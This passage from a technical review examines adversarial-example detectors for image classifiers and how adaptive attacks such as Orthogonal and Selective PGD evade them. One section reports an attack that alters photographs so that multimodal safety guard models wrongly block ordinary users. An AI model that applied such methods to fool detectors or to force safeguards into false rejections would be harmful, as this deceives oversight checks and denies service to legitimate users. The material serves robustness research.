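| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% | 62% |

At 8/255, every attack got through, and most still did at a threshold that would reject half of all ordinary images. The attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on one graphics card. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original detector's final classifier with a small neural network.

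Neither attack was always better. Orthogonal PGD got past Dense Layer Analysis only 37% of the time at the smaller budget, less than half as often as Selective PGD. A developer who ran only Orthogonal PGD would have greatly overestimated that detector. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method without adapting it to the defence.

In 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple detectors on CIFAR-10, two that used the classifier's outputs and two that used its activations. They used a separate attack for each detector's score. With thresholds set for about 5% false positives, between 98% and 100% of attacks got past the detectors. The AUCs were between 0.5% and 3%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the attacked images almost always looked less suspicious than ordinary ones.

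### Do opposing gradients protect a detector?

A designer might argue that a detector is safe if its gradient opposes the classifier's, because every step that makes the label more wrong also makes the image more suspicious. When the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a small step can't improve both scores for the attacker. Orthogonal PGD's step has length zero, and following a weighted sum of the gradients always worsens one of the scores.

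But gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of one point. Suppose that the attacker controls a single number u, which starts at 0 and can rise to 3. The classifier gives the wrong label when u is above 1, and the suspicion score is

g(u) = u·(3 − u) − 1.

At u = 0 the suspicion score is −1, so the detector accepts the input. Raising u moves the input closer to a wrong label but at first also raises the score, so the gradients for fooling the classifier and evading the detector are exactly opposed. The detector starts rejecting the input at about u = 0.38, well before the label changes. But the score peaks at u = 1.5 and then falls, and above about u = 2.62 the detector accepts the input again. An attacker who sets u to 2.8 therefore gets the wrong label without being rejected.

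The same thing can happen with real images. Crecchi and colleagues found that small alterations scored as suspicious but larger ones scored as normal. A search that never lets the suspicion score rise can't get past the small alterations to reach the larger ones. The attacker can instead fool the classifier first and lower the score afterwards, as Carlini and Wagner did with the density detector, or restart the search from many different points.

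An attack can succeed even if the classifier's and detector's gradients oppose each other everywhere. If the label changes at u = 1 and the detector rejects only above 1.2, the pipeline accepts and misclassifies every input in between. To rule out such attacks, the developer has to show that no point in the ball both changes the label and passes the detector. The joint certificate of Sheikholeslami and colleagues does this for their networks. Bryniarski and colleagues found that opposing gradients are common and designed Orthogonal PGD to deal with them.

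### Training the detector on worst-case inputs

Since adversarial training makes classifiers more robust, an obvious reply to these attacks is to apply it to the detector. Yin and colleagues did this in 2019 with a method they called asymmetrical adversarial training, also known as GAT. They train one detector h_k for each class k, using

min over θ_k of { average over x outside class k of [ max over δ in S of loss(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + average over x in class k of loss(h_k(x), 1) }.

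The "cat" detector learns to output 1 for unaltered pictures of cats and 0 for pictures of anything else, even those that PGD has altered to raise the detector's output as much as possible. The training never attacks the cat pictures, because an attacker who wants a wrong "cat" label has to pass something else off as a cat.

Yin and colleagues used these detectors in two ways. In the first, an ordinary classifier picks the label, and the detector for that label decides whether to accept the image. In the second, the detectors replace the classifier. The system chooses the label whose detector gives the highest output and rejects the image if that output is too low.

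The detectors held up well when the attack ran for more steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the first detector's AUC fell only from 0.922 to 0.920 when the attack increased from 20 to 500 steps. With a threshold that kept 95% of unaltered images, an attack that always succeeded needed an average L2 change of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector.

The system without a separate classifier made about as many errors under attack as the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues. The version with an ordinary classifier could match the ordinary classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, but only with a threshold that let many more attacks through. This is roughly what one would expect from Tramèr's theorems. GAT also takes a lot of computation, because each class needs its own network and its own adversarial training. Its robustness was measured with PGD, so it has no certificate,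 although Yin and colleagues describe it as giving a performance guarantee.

### RADAR and results that look too good

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) reported a much larger improvement. Its method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network as the detector. The detector was trained first on ordinary PGD examples, then on examples that Orthogonal PGD had made to fool both networks, with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

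After the first stage, the detectors caught ordinary PGD attacks perfectly, but an average of 84% to 99% of adaptive attacks got past them at a 5% false positive rate, depending on the images and the attack. After the second stage, the average was 0% to 2%. Lapid and colleagues also say that the method doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images. That is true of the classifier, but the pipeline still loses the classifier's correct labels for any unaltered images that the detector rejects.

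There are good reasons to doubt the low attack success rates. Measured success generally fell as the budget grew, and was as high as 17% at some budgets. A larger budget can't make the attacker's job harder, because it includes every image allowed under a smaller one. If 17% of attacks pass a given detector at a smaller budget, a success rate of at least 17% must be possible at 16/255. The attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

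Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's loss soon stopped falling and stayed high. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the same thing would happen if the search had got stuck. The step size of 0.03, almost half the budget, may have been too coarse to find small accepted regions.

Tramèr's conversion rule gives another reason to doubt RADAR's reported results. The ResNet-50 classifier labelled 93.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, the false positive rate was 5%, and the reported attack success rate was 0%, so robust accuracy with detection would be at least 88% at 16/255. By Tramèr's rule, a slow classifier could then reach 88% at 8/255, well above the RobustBench leader's 75.28%. RADAR probably makes the detector harder to evade, but these tests don't show by how much.

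*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports a similar warning sign. Detectors that read activations stop working when the developer replaces the classifier. GraphRectify keeps the main part of the trained detector and learns a small adapter that converts the new classifier's activations into a form the detector can use. Under attacks aimed at both stages, the adapted detector's average AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier.

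But the AUC was 0.836 under a one-step attack and 0.912 under a 100-step attack. A 100-step attack that worked properly should have lowered the AUC at least as much as a single step. Perturbation waste is a likely cause, because the attacks gave the classifier and the detector equal, fixed weights. The classifier's accuracy did fall to 9%, so the attacks fooled the classifier, but this is little evidence of how hard they tested the detector. The comparison between the two detectors may still hold, but neither AUC is a reliable measure of robustness.

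### A verifier trained against joint attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results from November 2026 look more believable, partly because they are much less impressive. Their system, described earlier, labels each input with an ordinary classifier and checks the label with an adversarially trained copy of that classifier, the verifier.

To train the verifier, they first build a "signature" for each class. This is a set of up to 256 activation values that best distinguish real members of the class from attacked images that the classifier wrongly puts there. For each training image with true label y, they then choose a wrong label r and use seven steps of PGD, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, to minimise

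(classifier's loss for r) − (verifier's loss for y) + 0.05 · (distance from the signature of r).

The classifier labels the resulting image r, the verifier no longer gives it its true label, and its activations resemble those of a real member of class r. The verifier learns to give such images their true label while still behaving much like the original classifier on unaltered images. The signatures are used only during training.

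For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 attacked images to which the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen, and counted how many the verifier accepted. They set the thresholds for about 5% false positives and averaged the figures over three training runs.

| Images | PGD, 8/255 | APGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack with refinement, 8/255 | L2 attack, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
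| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10, about 57% of L∞ attacks passed, compared with 98% to 100% for the four simple detectors. An attacker could also try again with a different wrong label, and if the two attempts were independent, at least one would pass about 82% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, which would suit a system that rarely comes under attack, the verifier caught only 21.5% of the PGD attacks.

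The verifier was trained only on PGD, but the other two L∞ attacks did no better against it, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised one attack. However, all three attacks use similar gradient searches, so these results don't rule out a stronger attack of another kind.

About 96% of the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 passed. The verifier had no training on L2 attacks, but these attacks also had a larger budget. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 pictures are originally 96 × 96 pixels, and at that size an 8/255 change can reach an L2 distance of about 5.2. If the verifier received them at full size, the L2 limit was the tighter of the two budgets, which would explain why only 38% passed. The size of the budget may therefore matter as much as the choice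 of norm.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to see which ones helped. In a CIFAR-10 test, leaving out the training on attacked images raised the share of attacks that passed from 53.8% to 99.8%. Leaving out the signatures lowered that share from 57.2% to 51.1% in the three-run comparison. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on unaltered images but seem to have made it slightly easier to evade.

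So the protection comes from adversarial training. About 57% of attacks pass, so the pipeline avoids accepting a wrong label on roughly 43% of the images that its classifier would otherwise label correctly. The small adversarially trained ResNet-20 that Palumbo and colleagues tested had no detector and labelled 47.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at 8/255. The comparison is rough because the attacks and networks were different. It also favours the verifier, because its attackers had to produce one particular wrong label, while those attacking the ResNet-20 could produce any.

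## What has been measured when a detector is added to an adversarially trained classifier

Two groups have added a detector to an adversarially trained classifier and measured the whole pipeline on CIFAR-10. Both report system robust accuracy above 90% at 8/255, even when the attacker knows about the detector. These would be very large gains, since the best classifier on RobustBench scores 75.28% without a detector. However, the reported accuracies don't fit well with other figures in the same papers.

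### BEYOND and its 50 copies

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, describe a detector called BEYOND, which compares each image with altered copies of itself. It uses a self-supervised network, which has learned without labels to give similar outputs for different versions of the same picture. It works as follows:

1. Make 50 copies of the image by combining flips, crops, colour changes and conversion to grey. The random seed is fixed, so an attacker can predict the alterations.
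2. Label the original with the main classifier. Label the copies with a small extra layer on top of the self-supervised network.
3. Count the copies whose label matches the classifier's label for the original.
4. Count the copies whose representation, the list of numbers that the self-supervised network computes for an image, is close to the original's.
5. Reject the image if either count is below its threshold.

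Cropping or recolouring an image tends to weaken a small adversarial change, so the altered copies often get a different label from the attacked original. A larger change can survive cropping or recolouring, but it tends to move the original's representation away from those of the copies. He et al. found that the label check worked better against small changes and the similarity check against large ones.

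BEYOND trains without attacked images, and the developer sets both thresholds on unaltered images to give a 5% false positive rate. The same self-supervised network can check any classifier that uses the same categories, so a developer can add it to a finished robust classifier without retraining either one. It has 20.6 million parameters, while the robust classifiers in the study have at least 254 million. But it took 1.12 seconds in the timing test and the fastest of those classifiers took 1.21, so running the two in sequence would nearly double the waiting time.

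The study paired BEYOND with four classifiers from RobustBench, two by Rebuffi and colleagues and two by Gowal and colleagues. AutoAttack targeted only the classifier. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the classifier's errors that BEYOND rejected.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy alone | With BEYOND | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi 2021, 70 layers | 66.2% | 84.4% | 54% |
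| Gowal 2021, 70 layers | 64.1% | 81.5% | 48% |
| Gowal 2020, 70 layers | 64.7% | 83.8% | 54% |
| Rebuffi 2021, 106 layers | 62.2% | 81.3% | 51% |

BEYOND rejected about half of the errors and added 17 to 19 points. With an ordinary classifier, it caught 93% of AutoAttack's images at the same false positive rate. The robust classifiers make some of their errors without any attack, and these are probably harder to detect. A change that fools a robust classifier may also look more like a real feature of another class, and so mislead the self-supervised network too.

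All eight accuracies are exact multiples of 0.1%, which suggests that the test used 1,000 images. If so, the standard error of the 84.4% accuracy is about 1.1 points, far too small to explain the gain.

### How clean accuracy appears to rise

In the same test, adding BEYOND apparently raised the first classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.23% to 92.83%. A detector can't raise system clean accuracy, because it never corrects a label. The explanation is in the appendix, where He and colleagues define accuracy as

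P(label correct and accepted) + P(label wrong and rejected).

This definition counts rejecting a mislabelled image as a success. The preprint, *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), gives the same figures without the definition, so a reader would naturally take them for ordinary accuracy.

The system clean accuracy can be worked out if the false positive rate was 5%, as the thresholds intended. Let b be the share of images that are correctly labelled but rejected, and d the share that are mislabelled and rejected. Then b + d = 5%, and the reported rise of 0.60 points is d − b. So d is 2.8%, b is 2.2%, and the system clean accuracy is 92.2% − 2.2% = 90.0%. The same calculation for all four classifiers gives:

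| Classifier | Clean accuracy alone | Reported with BEYOND | System clean accuracy | Mislabelled and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi 2021, 70 layers | 92.2% | 92.8% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Gowal 2021, 70 layers | 88.7% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 7.7% |
| Gowal 2020, 70 layers | 91.1% | 91.8% | 88.9% | 6.1% |
| Rebuffi 2021, 106 layers | 88.5% | 90.5% | 87.0% | 8.0% |

The true loss of clean accuracy is therefore modest, at about 1.5 to 2.2 points. BEYOND seems to reject about a third of the clean inputs that the classifiers mislabel but only about 2% of those they label correctly, so it is a fairly good detector of mislabelling as well as of attacks.

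### BEYOND against attackers who know about it

The study also attacked BEYOND with both versions of PGD that Bryniarski and colleagues designed to fool a classifier and a detector together. These are the system robust accuracies at a 5% false positive rate:

| Attack | Budget | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 0.01 | 88.4% | 96.3% |
| Selective PGD | 0.01 | 79.6% | 95.8% |
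| Orthogonal PGD | 8/255 | 13.8% | 94.5% |
| Selective PGD | 8/255 | 8.0% | 91.5% |

With an ordinary classifier, BEYOND resists attacks fairly well at the smaller budget but fails at 8/255. Using an adversarially trained classifier instead raises the result under Orthogonal PGD from 13.8% to 94.5%.

A third attack minimises a weighted sum:

(classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label) + (average loss for that label on the copies) − α · (average similarity between the copies and the attacked image).

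It left 19.5% with an ordinary classifier and 93.2% with an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 82% when the weight α was 0, 64% when it was 1 and 93% when it was 100. He and colleagues used α = 1, the most damaging of the six values they tried, but they tried none between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 10.

### Looking for jumps between layers

Yun and colleagues propose a detector that checks for inconsistencies inside the classifier. They assume that an attack changes activations only slightly at most layers but causes a large jump at a few. To test this, they compared altered images with their originals across 12 combinations of network and dataset. On average, 87.5% of attacked images showed an unusually large jump in at least one layer, compared with 3.6% of images that were only cropped, mirrored or noisy.

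A deployed detector doesn't have the original image, so it uses two indirect scores. For the first, the recovery score, small networks learn to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. They train only on clean images, so they should do worse on attacked ones. If e_k is the squared error for layer k, and n is the number of layers, the score is

RT = (log n − H(e)) · log(average of e_k).

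H(e) is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. The first factor is zero if every layer has the same error and largest if one layer accounts for nearly all of the error. The score is therefore high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.

The second score checks the final output. It uses a few learned transformations of the image, which the developer trains to change the activations of clean images as much as possible without changing the predictions. For each transformation, the detector computes

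log(H · Δℓ) − log Δz,

and then averages the results. H is the entropy of the classifier's original prediction, Δℓ measures how far the prediction for the transformed image is from the original label, and Δz measures how much the activations changed. An attacked image is often close to a decision boundary, so a small change in its activations can have a large effect on the prediction.

To combine the scores, the detector ranks each one against the scores of clean images, converts the rank to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and adds the squares. Suppose an image's first score is higher than 99% of clean scores and its second is higher than 90%. The matching values are 2.33 and 1.28, so the total is about 7.1. If the two scores were independent on clean images, a threshold of 6.0 would reject 5% of clean images, and it would reject this image too. Squaring also penalises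 unusually low scores, so an attacker can't evade the detector just by pushing both scores as low as possible.

Unlike BEYOND, this detector has to be retrained whenever the developer changes the classifier.

### Results for the layer detector

With an ordinary classifier and a 5% false positive rate, the detector had a system robust accuracy of 33.7% under Orthogonal PGD at 8/255. A weighted attack lowered this to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight it gave to the detector. Yun and colleagues list 13.8% for BEYOND beside their own 33.7%, but they copied that figure from the BEYOND paper rather than measuring it again. They give no result for Selective PGD, which was the most effective attack against BEYOND.

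Neither attack was consistently stronger. At a 50% false positive rate, Orthogonal PGD left 80.8% against the combined score, while the weighted attack left 68.5%. Against the recovery score alone, Orthogonal PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 56.2% compared with 75.6% under the weighted attack. Running only one of the attacks would have overestimated one of these detectors by at least 12 points.

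Against the same weighted attack, the detector combined with an adversarially trained classifier had a system robust accuracy of 93.3% to 93.6%. The appendix has a second set of results, for three classifiers with different levels of robustness. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Classifier alone | All attacked images rejected | Pipeline | Errors rejected | Correct labels rejected |
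|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 76% | 22% |
| 12.7% | 63.7% | 74.6% | 71% | 15% |
| 55.9% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 62% | 82% |

The most robust classifier mislabels 44.1% of attacked images. The detector raises the pipeline's score by 27.2 points, so it rejects 27.2/44.1, or 62%, of those errors. It rejects 73% of all attacked images, so the other 45.8 points must come from the 55.9% that the classifier labels correctly. The detector therefore rejects 45.8/55.9, or 82%, of the correctly labeled attacked images.

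With this classifier, the detector is therefore more likely to reject a correct label than a wrong one. The pipeline gives the right label for only about 10% of attacked images, compared with 55.9% for the classifier alone. With the two weaker classifiers, the detector mostly rejects errors. One possible reason is that an attack on a robust classifier often leaves the image near the decision boundary, where the label is still correct but the prediction has high entropy, which counts as a sign of an attack in the second score. An attack that succeeds may move the image further into the wrong class, where it looks more normal.

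Yun and colleagues don't report the false positive rate for these three results. If it was well above the usual 5%, the detector would reject fewer errors at 5%.

### Why 93% and 83% may be compatible

The gap between 93.3% and 83.1% may come partly from the choice of images. In the adaptive tests, Yun and colleagues count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which leaves out every mistake it makes on unattacked images.

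Suppose instead that the 83.1% covers all images, so the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts the other 16.9%. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 13% of unaltered images, much like the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, and that the detector accepts 84% of those mistakes, as it did with the ordinary classifier. Those mistakes account for 10.9 of the 16.9 points. The other 6.0 points come from the 87% of images that the classifier labelled correctly before they were altered, which is an error rate of 6.9%. Counting only those images, the pipeline would score 93.1%, almost the same as the reported 93.3% to 93.6%.

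This shows that a pipeline with a 93% score in the adaptive test could still return a wrong label for about one attacked image in six. It doesn't prove that the two results come from the same classifier, or that the appendix counts all images.

### Why the better-informed attacker does worse

A more serious problem with BEYOND's results is that the robust pipelines scored higher under attacks designed to evade the detector (91.5% to 94.5%) than under AutoAttack, which ignores it (81.3% to 84.4%). An attacker who knows about BEYOND can still submit the images that AutoAttack produced. So if both tests used the same classifier, budget and counting method, the pipelines' system robust accuracy is at most 84.4%.

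The tests may have used different classifiers. He and colleagues don't name the classifier in their adaptive tests, and they don't state AutoAttack's budget, although 8/255 is standard for these RobustBench models. The number of images may also differ, since all the adaptive results for the robust classifier at these two budgets are whole tenths of a percent, while several for the ordinary classifier aren't.

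The adaptive results also can't be shares of all images if the classifier was one of the four in the AutoAttack test. By the estimates above, between 5.0% and 8.0% of unaltered images get a wrong label from those classifiers and are still accepted by BEYOND. An attacker could leave those images as they are, so system robust accuracy can't be above 95.0% at any budget, but the reported figure at a budget of 0.01 is 96.3%. Either the classifier was more accurate than those four, or the count left out some of the errors.

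If the adaptive tests counted only images labelled correctly before the attack, the gap would narrow but not close. For the 70-layer Rebuffi classifier, 15.6% of images were accepted errors under AutoAttack. This classifier mislabels 7.8% of images without an attack. Even if all of those were among the accepted errors, the remaining 7.8% of images would come from the 92.2% that it labels correctly, which is an error rate of 8.5%. Its score on the narrower count is therefore at most 91.5%. The other three classifiers reach at most 92.0%, still below 94.5%.

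The attacker's goal more likely explains the rest. AutoAttack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Orthogonal PGD, as Bryniarski and colleagues ran it, succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label, chosen at random. The weighted attack from He and colleagues is also formulated for a chosen label. Requiring a particular label makes little difference with an ordinary classifier, because an attacker can usually make it give any label, but it could matter a great deal with a robust one.

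AutoAttack changed the label of 28% of the images that the 70-layer Rebuffi classifier had labelled correctly. If an attacker can push each of those images into only one of the nine wrong classes, an attack that picks its target at random will succeed on about 3% of images, and the classifier will score about 97% without any detector. The real score is probably lower, since many images can be pushed into more than one wrong class, but a score of 94.5% could still come almost entirely from the classifier. The study doesn't report the robust classifier's score on its own under these attacks, so readers can't tell how much BEYOND added.

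The attacks may also have missed adversarial examples that exist. On the narrower count, a score of 94.5% would require BEYOND to reject about 80% of the Rebuffi classifier's errors, compared with at most 70% under AutoAttack. Attacks designed to evade a detector shouldn't be easier for it to catch than attacks that aren't. He and colleagues also found that their adaptive attack did less damage when BEYOND used fewer copies, and suggest that the greater variety among a few copies makes the optimisation harder. If so, a better search might find adversarial examples that theirs missed.

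The weighted attack against the layer detector accepts any wrong label, but its search may also fail. On successful PGD attacks against the ordinary classifier, the gradient for causing a wrong label opposed the gradient for lowering the recovery score in 99.8% of cases. The median cosine between them was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. A robust classifier makes the search even harder because the attacker needs more of the budget just to change the label.

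A better test would run AutoAttack and several adaptive attacks on the same pipeline, try all nine wrong labels, and count an image as a failure if any attempt produces an accepted error. The result could not be higher than under AutoAttack alone.

### Checking the 94.5% against half the budget

Tramèr's theorem gives another way to check BEYOND's result, by comparing its robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 with the estimated 85% for the best classifier at 4/255. What 94.5% implies on that measure depends on which images it covers:

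- If it covers all images, 5.5% are accepted errors and the detector rejects another 5% when they are unaltered. The implied robust accuracy with detection is at least 89.5%.
- If it covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the classifier's accuracy matters too. With the 70-layer Rebuffi classifier, the pipeline rejects or mislabels 10.0% of unaltered images. Accepted errors add up to 5.5% of the 92.2% that the classifier labels correctly, or 5.1%. The implied figure is about 85%.
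- If an attack had to produce a randomly chosen label, no conversion is possible, because the stricter measure allows no accepted error of any kind.

The first reading implies a classifier about 4.5 points better than the best one known, which is hard to believe. The second implies a classifier about as good as the best of 2026, although the four named in the study date from 2020 and 2021. That is possible, but it would be surprising for a detector that fails almost completely with an ordinary classifier.

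The AutoAttack result is easier to believe. Accepted errors of 15.6% and a false positive rate of 5% imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 79.4%. If the Rebuffi classifier's accuracy falls linearly as the perturbation budget grows from 0 to 8/255, it is about 79% at 4/255. Adding BEYOND therefore seems to help about as much as halving the budget would, but only against an attack that isn't designed to evade it.

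### How much of the gain is secure

With the 70-layer Rebuffi classifier, the pipeline's system robust accuracy is between about 66%, which is the classifier's own robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and 84.4%. For the strongest classifier that Yun and colleagues tested, the range is 55.9% to 83.1%. The 55.9% is a less reliable minimum because it was measured under an attack also designed to lower the detector's score. An attack aimed only at the classifier would probably reduce the classifier's accuracy further.

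The detectors add at most the 18 and 27 points in between, and a better attack might remove much of that gain. With an ordinary classifier, the strongest reported attack on BEYOND reduced the system's robust accuracy to 8%. If an equally effective attack left BEYOND rejecting only 8% of the Rebuffi classifier's errors, the pipeline would score about 69%, less than three points above the classifier alone. Adversarial training may well prevent such a large drop, but neither study's attacks are strong enough to show that it does.

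## Attacks that force rejections, and what a rejection costs

Some attackers want the pipeline to reject an input, so they only need to find an x′ in B(x, ε) with D(x′) = 1, whatever label the classifier gives. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) uses the older term "availability violation" for attacks that deny legitimate users access to a service.

System robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection both count rejecting an altered input as safe. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* gives the example of a self-driving car that reads traffic signs. If someone alters a "speed limit 60" sign so that the pipeline rejects it, a person may need to step in. Both measures would score this as a success, even if the attacker only wanted to stop the car.

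Some detectors make it easy to force rejections. Yun and colleagues' detector rejected 82% of the attacked images that its most robust classifier still labelled correctly, so an attack that failed to change the label usually forced a rejection. Yin and colleagues' asymmetrical training doesn't help either, because it never teaches the "cat" detector to accept a cat picture that an attacker has altered.

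### Forced rejection of harmless photographs

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured forced rejection on four guard models, which check an image and a text request before a larger model answers. In their scenario, the attacker posts altered photographs online, and the guard blocks users who upload them with ordinary requests. Because the attacker doesn't know those requests in advance, the attack moves the guard's internal representation of the photograph towards those of many unsafe images. It also raises the probability of an "unsafe" verdict on a few sample requests.

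With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the guards rejected 70% to 81% of the altered photographs when the photographs were paired with realistic requests. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate against one guard only from 78% to 71%, and smoothing lowered it to 61%. The attacker needs the guard's parameters, though, because photographs altered to attack one guard worked against the others less than 4% of the time.

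The guards rejected at most 0.4% of the unaltered photographs, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this figure follows from the design of the test. Shi and colleagues used only photographs that a guard had already accepted and replaced any request that caused a false alarm. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes similar attacks that use text.

### Pricing a rejection by the size of the alteration

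*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* gives each rejection a loss ℓ(r) between 0 and 1, where r is the distance between the altered input and the original. The loss never rises as r grows, because a good classifier should cope with small alterations, while large ones can make an image hard to label. The paper uses two forms:

- The step loss is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t.

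The total robust loss assumes that the attacker causes the outcome with the highest loss for each input. If the pipeline accepts and misclassifies any version of the input within the budget, the loss is 1. Otherwise, the loss is the rejection loss of the nearest version that the pipeline rejects, or 0 if it rejects none. The total is the average of these losses over all inputs.

Since the developer may not know the right price in advance, the paper also defines a curve of robust error, s(α). This is the share of inputs for which the pipeline either rejects some version within αε or makes an accepted error within ε. At α = 0 it equals the robust error with detection. At α = 1 every rejection within the budget counts as an error, so adding a detector can't improve the result. If the rejection loss falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε, then

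total robust loss = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε).

This equals s(α₀) for the step loss and t·∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα for the ramp loss.

Suppose pipeline A makes accepted errors on 20% of inputs, and an attacker can force it to reject any of the others with 10% of the budget. Pipeline B makes accepted errors on 30% of inputs, but forcing it to reject the others takes 80% of the budget.

| Rejection loss | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
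|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0 (only rejecting unaltered inputs costs anything) | 20% | 30% |
| Step, α₀ = 0.1 | 100% | 30% |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 92% | 44% |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 72% | 30% |

A is better than B only when rejecting altered inputs carries little or no penalty. With the ramp loss, t would have to reach about 20 before A did better than B again.

The assumption that rejecting a more heavily altered input does less harm doesn't suit every use. A car that stops after a rejection causes the same trouble however much the attacker altered the sign, and people may not notice even the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. An operator worried about forced rejections should probably look at the curve near α = 1.

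### Consistency-based rejection under attack

The same paper proposes the attack-based check described earlier as a defence. The check rejects an image if PGD can change its label within a small "consistency radius". On CIFAR-10 it runs ten PGD steps from the image itself, with no random start, so the same image always gets the same result. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the pipeline is many times slower than the classifier alone.

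Let T(x) be the image where this search ends. To cause an accepted error, the adaptive attack searches for an image x″ such that the classifier confidently gives the same wrong label to both x″ and T(x″). One attack tries to force a rejection by making the classifier as unsure as possible, so that PGD can easily change the label. Another searches for an image x′ that gets a different label from T(x′). T has no usable gradient, so attacks that involve it use a substitute.

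The researchers ran all their attacks on 1,000 images and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. These are the total robust losses on CIFAR-10, with each threshold set to reject about 5% of the unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Training and rejection rule | 8/255, step, α₀ = 0 | 8/255, step, α₀ = 0.1 | 8/255, ramp, t = 2 | 16/255, step, α₀ = 0.1 |
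|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, confidence | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| TRADES, confidence | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 84.9% |
| Rectified confidence | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 88.7% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 72.3% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Standard adversarial training, consistency | 43.3% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES, consistency | 42.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 78.1% |

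At 8/255, the consistency check still beats confidence-based rejection by about seven points when rejecting a slightly altered image counts as an error. Under the same scoring, confidence-calibrated training fails on every image.

These averages don't show how often an attacker with the full budget can force a rejection. For standard adversarial training with the consistency check, the share of CIFAR-10 images that pass falls from about 57% at α = 0 to 44% at α = 1, so on about 13% of images the attacker can force a rejection but not an error. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, the share falls from 96% to 12%. With TRADES it falls to 0.4%, so an attacker can make that pipeline reject almost any digit.

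On the digits, the ranking of two methods also depends on how rejections are penalized. When only rejections of unaltered digits are penalized, standard training with the consistency check has a loss of 3.9%, compared with 6.0% for TRADES with confidence. Under the ramp loss with t = 2, standard training with the consistency check has the higher loss, at 13.3% compared with 7.5%.

### The trade-off on unaltered inputs

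*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* proves its trade-off using two error rates. The nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it accepts and mislabels. Suppose that the developer enlarges the region of rejected inputs:

- The nominal error rises by the share of unaltered inputs that lie in the added region and used to get the right label.
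- The adversarial error falls by the share of altered inputs that lie there and used to get the wrong label.

If both shares are above zero, one error rises whenever the other falls, no matter how the developer chose the region.

The proof covers only two classes, although an experiment on digits showed the same pattern with more. It assumes that the classifier's decision boundary stays fixed and that the new rejection region contains the old one, so a developer who retrains the classifier or moves a badly placed rejection region might lower both errors. The proof also keeps the altered inputs fixed as the region grows. A real attacker could switch to another altered input that is misclassified but accepted, and the developer would then lose clean accuracy for no benefit.

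This framework assigns no penalty to rejecting an altered input. Suppose instead that each such rejection carries a penalty of c and each wrong label a penalty of 1. If the rejection region is enlarged, and the classifier would have mislabeled a share m of the altered inputs in the added part, rejecting them lowers their average penalty by m(1 − c) through avoided errors and raises it by (1 − m)c through rejected inputs that would have been labeled correctly. The net reduction is m − c, so enlarging the region helps against attacks only where m is greater than c.

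*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) reaches a more favourable result for the case where people alter their own inputs to get a better decision. In that setting, an optimal abstention rule never leaves the decision-maker worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining. The decision-maker can always choose never to abstain, so this result is consistent with the trade-off.

Laidlaw and Feizi measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared CARL, which weights adversarial error by λ in training, with rejecting every input within a distance γ of a decision boundary. The CARL rows use a version of the loss that multiplies −log p_y by −log p_a, so the loss is low if either the true class or the reject class has a high probability.

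| Pipeline | Right label, unaltered | Rejected, unaltered | Wrong label, unaltered | Accepted errors under attack |
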